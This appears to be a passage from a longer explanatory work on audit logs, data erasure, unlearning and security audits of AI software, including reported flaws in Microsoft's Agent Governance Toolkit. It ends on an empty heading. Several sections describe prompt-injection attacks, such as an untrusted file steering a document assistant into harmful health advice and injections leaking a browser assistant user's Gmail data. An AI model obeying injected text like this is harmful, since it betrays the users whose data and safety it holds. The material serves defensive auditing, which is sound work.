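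Some tools that record the decisions of AI systems disguise personal data in the same way. Socket's *ai-audit-trail* describes a small open-source library that can disguise personal data in three ways before writing to the log. For example, it can replace an email address with the word "EMAIL", hide most of its characters, or substitute its SHA-256 digest. The description lists all three methods under a heading that refers to the right to erasure in European data protection law, and claims that the log never contains raw personal data.

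The digest option lets an auditor see that two entries concern the same person without reading that person's name. But the description mentions no secret key in the calculation, so anyone who has the log can test guesses against the digests. The library can disguise phone numbers and internet addresses this way. IPv4 addresses, the older and still common kind of internet address, have about 4.3 billion possible values, which a computer could try in just over four seconds at a billion a second. Nobody can list every possible email address, but a company's staff directory might contain 5,000, and trying those would take no noticeable time.

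If the library mixed a secret key into each digest, the same person would still have the same code, but someone without the key could not test guesses at the address. The company would have to keep the key away from the log. Replacing the address with "EMAIL" is safer still when nobody needs to connect entries from the same person.

The library also offers erasure by key destruction. If someone deletes a customer's name from an audit log's hash chain, the digests no longer match, so the library encrypts the name and calculates the digests from the encrypted version. When the company destroys the key, the name should become unreadable while the chain still passes its checks.

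In the published example, though, each key belongs to a *tenant*, an organisation that uses the system. If a bank is a tenant and one of its customers asks for erasure, destroying the bank's key would make every other customer's encrypted data unreadable too. The bank would need a separate key for each customer.

According to the description, destroying the key leaves the data "permanently unreadable", but the company that installs the library is responsible for storing keys securely. A nightly backup or an old page on a solid-state drive could contain a copy of the key. An auditor could check the backups by creating an entry for an invented customer, waiting for the next backup and then destroying the key. If she can restore the key from the backup and read the entry, the erasure is reversible.

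### Removing text from a language model

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called *parameters*, and information from one text can influence many of them rather than being stored in a separate file. If a developer has to remove someone's private details, the most thorough method is to train a new model without them, but this is expensive. The alternative is *unlearning*, which changes the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them.

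A developer might test this by asking for the details and checking that the model no longer gives them. That is a little like reading address 500 on the solid-state drive and finding zeros, because the model may have stopped answering that question while its parameters still contain the information. An outside tester could rephrase the question, or give the model the first half of the removed text and ask it to continue. With access to the parameters, she could also train the model briefly on related material that doesn't contain the details and see whether the details return.

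A model can sometimes guess a detail it never saw, so an outside tester would need something to compare the results with. One way is to add invented records to the training data, such as a made-up patient with a random ten-digit phone number, and have the developer remove them. A model that had never seen the record would have a one in 10 billion chance of guessing the number on its first try. If the supposedly cleaned model produces the number, the developer has not removed the record.

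## AI agent tools whose safety functions were not connected

In April 2026 Microsoft announced the Agent Governance Toolkit, free software that companies can add to their AI agents. It is supposed to confirm which agent is acting, check each action against the company's rules, and keep an audit log. Davi Ottenheimer, a security writer, read one version of the code and reported in flyingpenguin's *Authentication Bypass in Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit at 573f989* that the toolkit contained functions for confirming identity, but that the running system never called them.

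This is one reviewer's account, published on his own blog in a mocking tone. But Microsoft publishes the toolkit's code, so others can check much of what he says.

### What the toolkit promises

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes seven packages, with versions for Python, TypeScript, Rust, Go and .NET. A policy engine compares each action with the company's rules before the agent carries it out. Each agent has cryptographic keys to prove its identity and a trust score from 0 to 1,000 that depends on its behaviour. *Privilege rings* restrict what less trusted agents may do. Microsoft's tutorial *Trust and Identity* adds that every agent has a human sponsor and credentials that expire after 15 minutes.

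Microsoft reported more than 9,500 tests and continuous fuzzing. One of the lessons in its announcement was "Make security the default, not an add-on".

Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples uses two agents. The records agent may open patients' files, while the billing agent may read only invoices. The rules depend on which agent makes a request, so the toolkit needs a reliable way to tell the two apart.

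### Names that the toolkit did not verify

According to Ottenheimer, each request in the Go version contained an agent's name, and the toolkit accepted that name without checking it. If the billing agent sent a request in the records agent's name, the toolkit would apply the records agent's rules and log the action under that name.

The Rust and Python versions took the name from whatever program called them. The TypeScript version took it from settings that the developer wrote, and left any checking to the developer's program. Ottenheimer accurately presents all five versions as sharing one defect, but they are probably not equally dangerous. An agent can't easily change a name that a developer has fixed in the settings, whereas anyone who sends a request over a network can choose what it contains.

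The .NET version first looked for an identity that the company's sign-in system had confirmed. If there was none, it used a value that the caller could set, and if that was missing too, it gave every caller the same anonymous name. A hospital that forgot to connect its sign-in system could therefore have a log that attributed every action to one anonymous agent, and all its agents would share one request limit. The toolkit gave no error or warning. If it had failed closed, refusing the requests, someone at the hospital would have noticed the mistake on the first day.

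### Six functions with no callers

Ottenheimer searched the Rust version for every place that called six of its protective functions:

| Function | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Peer check | Confirm another agent's identity |
| Session authenticator | Confirm that a request comes from a signed-in agent |
| Message signer | Sign messages and verify their signatures |
| Trust check | Decide whether an agent's trust score is high enough |
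| Ring check | Decide whether an agent's privilege ring permits an action |
| Log check | Detect changes to the audit log |

The auditor found that all six safety functions were called only in tests, so they were not connected to the software in normal use. Similarly, the sVote voting system contained a safe method but did not use it, which left its voting proofs open to forgery.

A reasonable objection to this finding is that the toolkit is a library, code for other developers to use in their own programs, and some library functions have no callers until a developer adds them. A search of the library can't show whether its users' programs call these functions.

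Ottenheimer's next finding answers much of this objection. The Rust gateway handles agents' requests to use tools, and its *constructor*, the code that assembles it from its parts, accepted six parts, including a rate limiter and an audit log, but had no place for an authenticator, a signer or a trust check. The .NET and Go constructors had the same gap. A developer could still have put her own identity check in front of the gateway, but only if she knew that the toolkit didn't include one. Microsoft had announced that governance was part of the path every action takes, not an optional wrapper.

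Microsoft's *Releases* page partly supports Ottenheimer. Its notes for version 3.6.0, from May 2026, describe the privilege rings as "previously stubs", meaning placeholders for code not yet written. The April announcement had listed the rings as a feature. The notes don't specify which language versions contained stubs, so they don't confirm the finding about Rust in particular.

Connecting the trust check would not have been enough either. Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.2.2*, the published source of the Rust package, gives an agent it has never seen a score of 500. The default threshold for trust is also 500, so a new agent passes. A known agent's score falls by 5% for every hour without a new result. An agent that has completed one task successfully has 510 points, but after an idle hour it has about 485 and fails the check. A developer can change these settings, but one of the package's tests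 checks that a new agent is trusted when both numbers are 500, so the programmers apparently intended new agents to pass.

### How every test can pass

The following sketch is much simpler than the toolkit's code, but it has the same gap:

```
function verify(name, proof):
    return true if proof matches the key registered for name
    otherwise return false

function handle(request):
    if the rules allow request.name to do request.action:
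        write request.name and request.action to the log
        carry out request.action

Test 1: verify(Records, proof from Records) returns true
Test 2: verify(Records, proof from Billing) returns false
Test 3: handle(allowed request from Records) writes a log entry
Test 4: handle(forbidden request from Billing) does nothing
```

All four tests pass. The first two confirm that `verify` accepts real proofs and rejects false ones, and the other two confirm that `handle` applies the rules and writes to the log. But `handle` never calls `verify`, so the billing agent can still use the records agent's name.

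Another thousand tests of the same two kinds would not reveal the gap. It takes a test that joins the two parts:

```
Test 5: handle(request in the name of Records, without proof) is refused
```

This test fails until someone makes `handle` call `verify` and stop if the result is false. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party summary, later reported more than 13,000 tests, but that total doesn't show how many resemble the fifth test.

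### A check that verified its own signature

Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination*, a specification for the toolkit, describes how agents should verify each other by *challenge and response*. The records agent sends the billing agent a random number. The billing agent signs it with its private key and returns the signature, which the records agent checks with the billing agent's public key. Because the number is new each time, an impostor can't reuse an old signature.

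According to Ottenheimer, the Rust function for this generated a random number, signed it with a key already held on the local computer, and then checked its own signature, all without contacting the other agent. The result was always positive. He found the same logic in the .NET and TypeScript versions, although the .NET version first compared two identifiers. The Go version checked only that the public key had the right length.

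Microsoft's published source matches his description of the Rust function. The function receives the other agent's name but never uses it. A comment above the code says that the other agent signs the number, so a reviewer who trusted the comment would have believed that the check worked. The file's only test of this function supplies a valid identity and expects success, so a function that always returned "true" would also have passed.

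Microsoft's *RELEASE NOTES v3.1.0* had already listed a fix for forged identities in the trust handshake, but the self-signing check was still in version 3.2.2.

Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.7.0*, from May 2026, contains a much better handshake. It stores the challenge, rejects replies after 30 seconds, and checks the signature against a key it registered earlier. But the signature covers only the challenge. The other agent's trust score and list of permissions come from the unsigned part of the reply, so a registered agent could overstate both. Another function in the same file, also named as a peer check, marks an agent as verified without requiring a signature, as long as the agent is registered and has a high enough score and the required permissions. A developer who chose this function because of its name would learn that the hospital had registered an agent called Records, but not whether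 Records had sent the request.

### A log that failed its own check

Microsoft's *Module audit* describes the Rust version's log as an append-only hash chain, meaning the program can add entries but not change or remove them. Ottenheimer found that the program kept this log only in memory, so a restart erased it. If the records agent opened 40 patients' files during the day and the hospital restarted the server that night, the log entries for those files would be lost.

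A developer could also limit the number of entries, to save memory. When the log was full, the program dropped the oldest entry to make room for the next. With a limit of three, the log would change like this:

| Stage | Entries in the log | First entry's link | Result of the log check |
|---|---|---|---|
| After three actions | 1, 2, 3 | Empty | Intact |
| After four actions | 2, 3, 4 | Digest of entry 1 | Altered |

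The log check required the first entry to have no link to an earlier one. Entry 2 has such a link because it was never meant to come first. The check would therefore report tampering from the fourth action onwards, even if nobody had touched the log. If someone later changed an entry, the result would look the same.

Ottenheimer describes this as a failure under normal load. That is fair for a busy system whose developer has set a limit. Without a limit, the fault does not occur, but the log uses more and more memory. Few people would have seen the false alarm anyway, because only the tests called the log check.

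One way to repair the check is to save the digest of the last dropped entry and compare it with the link in the first remaining entry. As with any hash chain, an outside witness should hold the saved digest. Ottenheimer recommends copying each entry to permanent storage outside the toolkit as soon as the program writes it. This would also preserve the dropped entries.

### Later fixes, advisories and stated limits

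Ottenheimer's post has no date. Some of the folders it mentions first appeared in version 3.3.0, which Microsoft released on 27 April 2026, so he probably read code from about that time or a little later.

Microsoft's *agentmesh 4.0.0*, the documentation for a Rust version released in June, describes changes that address several of Ottenheimer's findings. Developers can now attach a session authenticator to the gateway. The gateway requires an authenticated session before it considers a request, and it denies requests submitted the old way. Ottenheimer had also found 12 identical files in two separately published Rust packages, so a fix to one package would not fix the other. One of the packages now refers to the other.

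According to the documentation, the gateway refuses unauthenticated requests before the audit code runs. Unless another part of the system records these refusals, the hospital would not learn that somebody had tried 500 times to get in. The documentation also covers only the Rust version, so it doesn't show that Microsoft repaired the Go and .NET versions in the same way.

Microsoft's notes for version 4.0.0 list more than 15 security fixes, including one for automatic trust in unknown identities. The notes do not mention Ottenheimer, and his post does not mention a reply from Microsoft. The company may have acted on his review or found the same problems independently. Microsoft's *Reporting a Security Vulnerability* asks people to report flaws in the toolkit privately, and says an acknowledgement typically takes 24 hours and a first assessment five business days. Ottenheimer does not say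 whether he reported the flaws privately before publishing.

A copy of Microsoft's *SECURITY.md* from April 2026 lists two advisories, both for defects fixed in version 2.1.0. The high-severity advisory covered a defect that let certain invalid numbers in an agent's budget bypass a kill switch, so that agents kept running after the organisation had reached its spending limit. The medium-severity advisory covered errors when several operations ran at once. Neither concerned identity, so a company that relied only on the advisories would have had no reason to suspect that nothing called the toolkit's identity functions.

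Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* lists 12 limits of the toolkit. If a developer forgets to load any rules, the toolkit allows every action, while its dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft credits this finding to an outside red-team analysis by Periculo. The toolkit also judges each action separately, so an agent allowed to read a database and post messages could post the customer list in a public channel.

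The same document states that the log records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but does not verify the outcome. For example, an entry showing that the records agent sent a file to an insurer would not prove that the insurer received it. A copy of the document from May does not mention the unverified names or the log that disappeared at a restart. A buyer who read all 12 limits could still have believed that the log identified the right agent.

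### Tracing callers and testing for refusal

Ottenheimer found the unattached controls by *caller tracing*. An auditor picks a protective function, finds every call to it outside the tests, and follows each call back towards the point where requests enter the system. If no path reaches an entry point, the function is probably unattached. The auditor can also follow a request forwards from the entry point until the system acts, noting which checks it passes through. This direction is better for finding a route that avoids the check, like the hospital's export tool.

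A text search can miss code that calls a function. Some programs choose which function to call while running, for example from a settings file, so the function's name never appears beside the call. Toyota's calculation of stack use was too low partly because it left out indirect calls like these. An auditor who finds no callers should confirm the result by running the system.

The other method is an *end-to-end rejection test*, in which the auditor sends a complete request that the system ought to refuse. Ottenheimer advises anyone considering such a product to send an unsigned request to the running system and see whether it refuses. The auditor should also send an otherwise identical request with a correct signature. If the system accepts the signed request and refuses the unsigned one, the missing signature caused the refusal. If it refuses both, its rules may forbid the action regardless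 of who asks, so the test doesn't show whether the system checks identity.

Tracing callers alone would not have exposed the faulty peer check if the gateway had called it. The auditor would have had to read the function closely to see that it signed its own challenge. A test that presented an impostor and expected a rejection would have failed, revealing a problem without anyone reading the code. But a failed test does not show where the fault is or how many other functions are disconnected, so an auditor would then go back to tracing.

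The auditor also has to choose bad requests that can expose the flaw. Ottenheimer compares the toolkit with Azure SRE Agent, another Microsoft product, in which Enclave described a flaw. That service checked that a caller's credential was valid, but not that the caller belonged to the customer's organisation. It would have passed the simplest test by refusing a request with no credential. Only a request with a valid credential from a different organisation would have revealed the flaw. For the repaired Rust gateway, a similar test would combine the billing agent's valid session with the records agent's name.

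Other gaps affect only one kind of request. Microsoft's *AutoJack* (2026) describes an authentication layer in AutoGen Studio, a tool for building agents, that did not cover one class of request. An auditor would need at least one test for each way into the system to check that it rejects the requests it should, and would have to repeat the tests on a fresh installation with default settings. The anonymous name in the .NET toolkit appeared only when nobody had configured the sign-in system, so a tester with a configured copy might never have seen it.

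### Files missing from Copilot's log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarise a company's documents. When it uses a file to answer an employee, the company's audit log should record the file. In July 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security firm Pistachio, noticed that under some conditions Copilot summarised a file but the log did not record the access.

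Korman described the case the following month in a blog post, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. He had been testing the logs for a product his company was building. He wrote that the gap could occur by accident as well as on purpose. He reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in mid-August. He later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security firm Zenity, had found the same problem about a year earlier.

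According to Korman, Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below its highest rating, and told him it did not plan to notify customers. It also did not assign a CVE number, the public label that lets companies track a known vulnerability. Microsoft's reason was that it had repaired its own service, so customers had nothing to install.

That is a good reason not to send out installation instructions, but the repair could not add the log entries that Copilot had failed to write. Suppose the hospital had investigated an employee in June 2025 and cleared her because the log showed no access to a patient's file. The hospital would have had to come across Korman's post to know that the log was unreliable.

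## What audits of many projects find, including AI software

Counts from many audits are a better guide to what an ordinary audit finds than the defects described so far, which became known because they were serious or embarrassing. One such count for AI software comes from Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics. Starting in late 2024, they audited 25 open-source projects for training language models, running them or building applications on them. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that pays for open-source security work, funded the audits with support from OSTIF.

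The auditors chose 25 projects, including LangChain, Ollama and AutoGPT, based on their popularity, activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and relevance to AI development. Eight of the 25 belong to Hugging Face, so the totals partly reflect that company's practices.

Ada Logics did not coordinate with the projects' developers beforehand. It examined how each project was run, for example whether anyone reviewed changes, and then spent four hours reading each project's code, or 100 hours in total. It reported defects privately and did not publish which project had which defect, so outsiders can't check whether the developers fixed them.

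### What the figures count

| Result | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 19 | Projects that ran no security-focused static analysis |
| 20 | Projects with at least one dependency that had a known vulnerability |
| 16 | Projects with no policy telling people how to report a vulnerability |
| 10 | Vulnerabilities specific to AI or language models, in all 25 projects together |
| Nearly 50 | Bugs that fuzzing found in a single project |

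The figures 19 and 16 are counts of missing precautions. A project that never runs a static analyser may still have good code, but its developers have less reason to think it does. Only one of the six projects that used static analysis ran it on every change.

A *dependency* is outside code that a project relies on. Five projects had 100 or more dependencies with known vulnerabilities, and another five had nine or fewer. A known vulnerability in a dependency does not always endanger the project, because the project may never use the faulty part. In a few projects, most of the vulnerable dependencies were in example code that users were unlikely to deploy. Finding out which vulnerabilities matter takes more work. IQT Labs' *AI Assurance* describes the lab's audit of a deepfake detector it had built itself. Its staff looked up the known vulnerabilities in each dependency, then checked whether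 anyone could exploit them in the detector.

The fuzzing result comes from a project written in a memory-unsafe language, in which a small mistake can make a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. Ada Logics wrote fuzzing programs for the project and connected them to OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs such programs continuously. At least 10 of the nearly 50 bugs affected security. These are separate from the 10 AI-specific vulnerabilities. Two of the 25 projects already had fuzz tests, but neither ran them automatically.

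None of the projects consistently had two maintainers approve each change, and many accepted some changes without any review. Requiring two approvals is demanding for a small group of volunteers. The Chromium OS study found no significant benefit from extra reviewers, but it did not examine deliberate contributions of malicious code, which are the main reason Korczynski and Korczynski recommend a second approval.

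### The defects specific to AI

The auditors focused the four-hour reviews on ten common risks that OWASP, a security organisation, lists for language-model applications. They describe examples of three kinds of vulnerability.

Several of the findings were *prompt injections*, in which text from an untrusted source acts as an instruction to the model. Suppose the hospital has a chatbot for patients. The program joins the hospital's instructions and the patient's message into one text, with markers showing the model where each begins and ends. If the program does not remove any such markers from the patient's message, part of that message can pass for the hospital's instructions. One of the audited projects had this defect, which resembles SQL injection.

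Two findings concerned programs that downloaded data for a model and used it without checking that it was the expected data. Anyone who took over the server could have replaced the data. Checking it against a recorded digest would have revealed the change, but the auditors found no project among the 25 that verified the digest, signature or origin of its data.

Another finding concerned an application that answers questions about documents and images, whose users might upload files from people they don't trust. The auditors could make the model give harmful health advice or ignore the other files by controlling just one file. They found this by thinking about what the application was for, and could not point to a faulty line of code. They acknowledge that no available mechanism prevents such attacks. Reviewers could disagree about whether this is a defect in one project or a weakness of every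 application that gives untrusted documents to a language model. Those who took the second view would have counted fewer than 10 vulnerabilities.

The figure also doesn't show that AI-specific defects are more common than ordinary ones, because the auditors were mainly looking for AI-specific defects. The projects' earlier history suggests that ordinary defects are more common. Only one of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the projects over the previous two years belonged to a class on OWASP's AI list, and the auditors considered even that one a traditional type.

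### What 23 audits of smart contracts found

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that can move money or other assets without anyone's further approval. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (Groce, Feist and colleagues, 2019) classifies all 246 findings from 23 audits by Trail of Bits, where three of the four authors worked. The audits took six person-weeks on average, much longer than the four-hour reviews, and each produced between two and 22 findings.

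The table shows some of the 22 types. The last column counts findings that the auditors rated as both severe and easy to exploit.

| Type of defect | Findings | High severity | High severity, low difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input not properly checked | 89 | 19 | 10 |
| Access control | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| Upgrading or changing the contract | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Race conditions | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 13 | 4 | 3 |
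| Logging | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Authentication | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cryptography | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All 22 types | 246 | 60 | 27 |

Failures to check input made up more than a third of the findings. Together with access control problems, they accounted for 16 of the 27 most urgent findings. Colleagues reviewing Chromium OS code also missed most of the defects of these two types that the researchers traced. An outside auditor would expect to find defects that colleagues tend to overlook, but this comparison is only suggestive because the two kinds of software have little in common.

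None of the nine logging defects was rated above low. Groce and colleagues also examined 37 public audits by two other firms, ChainSecurity and ConsenSys Diligence. Those contained 12 more logging findings, one rated medium and none high. The low ratings are reasonable for smart contracts, because a missing log entry doesn't take anyone's money and the blockchain keeps its own record of transactions. In Humboldt County, though, the vote-counting software's log should have been the record of deleted ballots. If auditors rate a logging gap by its immediate harm, it will end up near the bottom of the report, and a reader who looks only at the severe findings will miss it.

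The 23 smart contract audits had only one finding about cryptography, compared with 12 in a random sample of 15 Trail of Bits audits of other software. Groce and colleagues explain that writing new cryptography inside a smart contract is slow and expensive, so few developers try. Their percentages for the 15 audits add up to about 200%, perhaps because one finding could belong to several types, so the counts are safer to use.

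The most common type of finding also varies from firm to firm. Access control problems were the most common at ChainSecurity, and arithmetic problems were the most common at ConsenSys Diligence, where failures to check input made up only 6% of the findings. The firms audited different contracts and sorted their findings differently, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the code.

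### What tools and tests could have caught

Groce and colleagues estimated how many of the findings an automated tool could have detected. They considered static analysis and *property-based testing*, in which someone states a rule that should always hold and a tool runs the program on many inputs to look for one that breaks it. For the hospital program, a rule might be that every export adds a line to the log.

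| Method | All 246 findings | The 27 most urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Property-based and similar testing | 91 (37%) | 17 (63%) |
| Static analysis | 65 (26%) | 9 (33%) |
| At least one of the two | 126 (51%) | 21 (78%) |

These are upper limits because they assume a skilled user who thinks of the right rules and is willing to sort through false alarms. The actual audit reports explicitly credited a tool with only four findings, although tools may have helped with others. The estimates for the two other firms were similar, at 51% and 52% of all findings.

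Property-based testing requires someone to think of the rule first, which limits it most for logging. As Groce and colleagues point out, developers who write a test for a log entry have probably remembered to write the entry too. Someone at the hospital's supplier would have had to wonder whether exports reached the log before they could state the rule about exports. Static analysis may do better, because a tool can look for important changes that have no log entry beside them.

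The estimates are also based on the tools of 2019. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) calls finding bugs "the easy part" now that AI models can run many of these techniques, so the share of bugs that only a human reader can find has probably fallen.

The researchers also compared the audit results with the *unit tests*, short tests of individual parts, that the developers had already written. Fourteen of the 23 audited projects had considerable unit tests, and auditors found an average of 11.1 defects per project in this group. In the three projects with weak tests, the average was 11. Auditors found nine defects in one of the two projects with no tests and four in the other, fewer than in most of the other projects. The amount of testing did not correlate significantly with the number of defects found, whether the researchers counted all defects or only the severe ones.

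Groce and colleagues conclude that even substantial unit tests probably don't prevent the kinds of defects that auditors find. This conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support. The comparison doesn't account for each project's size or complexity, and any defects the tests caught had been removed before the audit. Still, the result shows that having many tests is a poor reason to skip an audit. The example of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which has thousands of tests, also suggests this.

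### OSTIF's yearly totals

OSTIF published 24 audits in 2025, with 231 findings, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The average of nearly 10 findings per audit is close to that in the smart-contract study. Sixteen findings were of critical or high severity, 34 medium, and 181 low or informational. Only 22% were medium or above, compared with 52% of the smart-contract findings.

OSTIF's projects do not necessarily have milder defects. The report counts findings "with security impact" but does not define the phrase or explain how the eight audit firms applied it. The report also includes informational findings, which pose no immediate risk by Groce and colleagues' definition. A firm that reports every small suggestion as a separate finding will have a lower share of severe findings than a firm that puts its suggestions in an appendix.

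The totals also vary with the funder. For audits funded by the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, OSTIF (2026) reports 66 findings, 27 of them (41%) of medium severity or higher. The annual total probably includes some of these findings already, so adding the two totals would count those findings twice. Totals from different years are also hard to compare, because OSTIF (2025) counted audits "completed or in progress" for 2024, while the next report counted published audits.

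OSTIF has also given two different figures for the share of findings that developers fixed. In its annual report, OSTIF says they fixed all the findings of medium severity or above and 80% of the rest, or about 84% of the total. In a post announcing the report, it put the share at over 98%. OSTIF says in both places that developers fixed the 50 more serious findings, which is the more important result.

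### Recent audits of AI infrastructure

In January and February 2026, Trail of Bits audited ExecuTorch, which runs AI models on phones and other devices. Woeste's *PyTorch ExecuTorch Audit Complete!* reports 42 findings, of which eight were high severity, 14 medium, 19 low and one undetermined. The total is about four times the average in the smart-contract study. Most of the findings concerned data validation, partly because the auditors focused on how the software loads model files and checks their contents. The auditors recommended a complete review of the software's components.

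The firm X41 D-Sec audited vLLM, a program that runs language models and answers requests from many users at once. Alpha-Omega, which paid for the audit, says it is complete. A company that runs vLLM can require a secret key so that only its customers can use the model. CERT.UG's *vLLM OpenAI-Compatible API Server Authentication Bypass Allows Unauthenticated AI Inference Access (CVE-2026-48746)* describes one of the defects X41 found. vLLM decided whether a request needed a key by working out which address the request was for, partly from information the caller supplied. When the result differed from the real address, vLLM could let the request through without a key.

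This check was connected to the running system, unlike the identity functions in Microsoft's toolkit, and it would have passed a simple test because it refused ordinary requests without a key. The defect was present from version 0.3.0 until 0.22.0. According to a security record from NixOS, an operating system project, it arose from Starlette, a component that vLLM uses, and from Starlette's trust in web servers. An auditor of vLLM or Starlette could reasonably have listed it as a finding.

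Version 0.22.0 also fixed a defect listed in NVD, the US government's database of vulnerabilities, as *CVE-2026-41523* (2026). The developers had written a security check as an *assertion*, a statement that Python skips in optimised mode. Static analysers can flag this pattern, which is one reason it matters that 19 of the 25 AI projects did not use them.

Security companies also examine AI software without being hired by its developers. Researchers at Check Point found that LiteLLM, a program that companies use to connect to several AI providers, lacked a permission check. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway*, anyone with an account could have taken over the program. An engineer at another security company told the magazine that these were "familiar application security failures".

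Other findings depend on how language models work. Trail of Bits audited the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser and found four prompt injection techniques that could make it send out a user's private Gmail data. Like the application that read untrusted documents, the assistant is meant to read material strangers have written.

### Why the totals are hard to compare

The projects that receive audits are not a random sample, because someone has to pay and the developers usually have to agree. In the forum post *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*, OSTIF's founder, Derek Zimmer, offered the maintainers a free audit. Developers who accept such offers probably care more about security than those who don't reply. Some also have a direct incentive to accept. According to OSTIF's *2025 CNCF Managed Audit Program Report* (2026), completing an audit and repairing the defects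 is crucial for projects that want to reach "Graduated" status, the CNCF's highest level. Ada Logics didn't ask developers for consent, but it chose popular projects, and the many obscure ones may be worse.

A company may also keep an embarrassing report to itself. Five of the 23 audits in the smart-contract study were unpublished, and Groce and colleagues saw no obvious difference between those and the public ones. This is reassuring, but it covers only one firm's clients over about two years. The researchers had only public reports from the other two firms, so they could not make the same comparison for them.

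Severity ratings differ even for the same defect. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) gives two scores for a vulnerability in Meta's software for its Llama models, 6.3 (medium) and 9.3 (critical) out of 10. The software accepted network data in a Python format that can run code when loaded. The security firm Oligo then found nearly identical code in five other programs for running AI models, including vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. In at least a few cases, developers had copied it directly, so the six vulnerable programs might stem from only one or two original mistakes.

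The total also depends on who confirms the findings. *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026) describes a fuzzing tool from the University of Maryland that sends many overlapping requests to vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. In some cases, one user's private text appeared in another user's session. Of the 16 vulnerabilities the researchers counted, the developers confirmed 10, and four received CVE numbers. Someone comparing two programs would need to use the same kind of count for both.

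Longer or more powerful searches also find more flaws. Monthly security reports and enquiries to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine to roughly 70 as AI tools improved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. The increase reflects more people and tools searching, and is not evidence that the code got worse.

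Among the 25 AI projects, 13 had publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from the previous two years. Korczynski and Korczynski looked for signs of earlier security work in the other 12 and found none. Someone choosing the project with the fewest known vulnerabilities would therefore have picked one that, as far as the auditors could tell, nobody had examined for security problems. The absence of known vulnerabilities is better evidence of security when it follows an audit. X41 D-Sec's *X41 releases the audit report of Rust-VMM* (2023) reports that the firm read the source code of Rust-VMM, a set of components for running virtual machines, and found no vulnerabilities, only issues that could become risks if the code changed.

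## What AI models find and miss when they audit code

In June 2026, two auditors at ISGroup, an Italian security firm, used AI models to search the source code of GlobaLeaks, open-source software that lets whistleblowers report wrongdoing anonymously. The company that makes GlobaLeaks paid for the audit. *What Can an Attacker Find With an LLM?* (Ongaro and Fiorillo, 2026) lists 29 vulnerabilities, 12 ways to slow or block the service, and 42 recommendations for hardening the software. Using the models cost about $3,140.

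GlobaLeaks was not an easy target because six firms, including ISGroup, had audited it between 2013 and 2024, and its developers had made 183 changes in the month before this review.

### What the models found in GlobaLeaks

At first the auditors asked the models to examine one part of the software at a time, but this mostly found local problems. They then took 40 categories of weakness from a public catalogue, such as errors in logging or in permissions, and had a model search the whole codebase for one category at a time. Each search took two to seven hours.

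The models found two high-severity defects. When a user changed her password, the web page asked for her current password, but the server ignored it, so anyone who sat down at her unattended computer could have locked her out of her account. GlobaLeaks already had a function that asks for confirmation before sensitive operations, but nobody had added password changes to its list. The other defect was that the normal sign-in blocked accounts an administrator had disabled, but the password reset did not, so a dismissed employee could get back in.

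In both cases, one route lacked a check that similar routes had. Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, says in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* that language models are especially good at finding such inconsistencies. This strength is useful because developers reviewing each other's Chromium OS code often missed access control defects.

The models also found three gaps in the audit log. The people who receive whistleblowers' reports could export a report, black out parts of it, or add and delete files without leaving a reliable entry. Ongaro and Fiorillo write that an action without a trace defeats the purpose of a log, yet they rated all three gaps "informational" and listed them as hardening rather than among the 29 vulnerabilities.

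### What the model fee leaves out

The $3,140 paid only for the use of the models. Ongaro and Fiorillo treated everything the models produced as a hypothesis. People traced each candidate through the code, reproduced some of the faults, removed duplicates, and decided how serious each one was. GlobaLeaks' developers then checked the facts of the remaining candidates and pointed out any that they had already fixed or that nobody could exploit, but ISGroup made the final decisions.

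The auditors put the cost at about $77 for each of the 41 vulnerabilities and service problems, excluding human work. They do not report how many hours that work took. If two people had spent a week on it at $100 an hour each, their time would have added $8,000, raising the cost per defect to about $270.

The false alarm rate is also unknown, because the auditors threw out unsupported claims, duplicates and generic advice before they drew up the published list, and they don't say how many. Of the 110 candidates on that list, they set aside 27, about a quarter. They had no comparison group of people working without models. Because GlobaLeaks' code and earlier audits are public, the models may have been trained on them.

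Of the 29 vulnerabilities, 14 were of medium or high severity. GlobaLeaks (2026) announced that the vast majority of the findings were low or informational, which is fair if the recommendations count as findings. GlobaLeaks also said it had fixed all the confirmed vulnerabilities as of version 5.0.96, which it released on 24 June, a week before the audit ended. ISGroup did not retest the fixes, and in its report it still advises the project to close the remaining issues.

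### A proof for the wrong file

Oversight is a small open-source project by Zion Boggan. It seals documents so that only chosen recipients can open them, and marks each copy so that the owner can trace a leak. In April 2026 Boggan asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to audit the code. He describes nine findings in Oversight's *v0.4.4*.

One of them concerned the public log in which Oversight records sealed documents. Each entry contains a signed statement with the document's digest. Suppose the hospital seals and logs a patient's consent form, and someone later presents the proof from that entry with a different form:

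| Question | Answer for the second form |
|---|---|
| Is the signature genuine? | Yes |
| Is the entry in the log? | Yes |
| Does the digest in the entry match this form? | Oversight did not check |

Oversight would have accepted the proof even though it belonged to another file. Every part of the proof was real, so nobody had to forge a signature or change the log. The program now also compares the digests.

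### Revocation and failing closed

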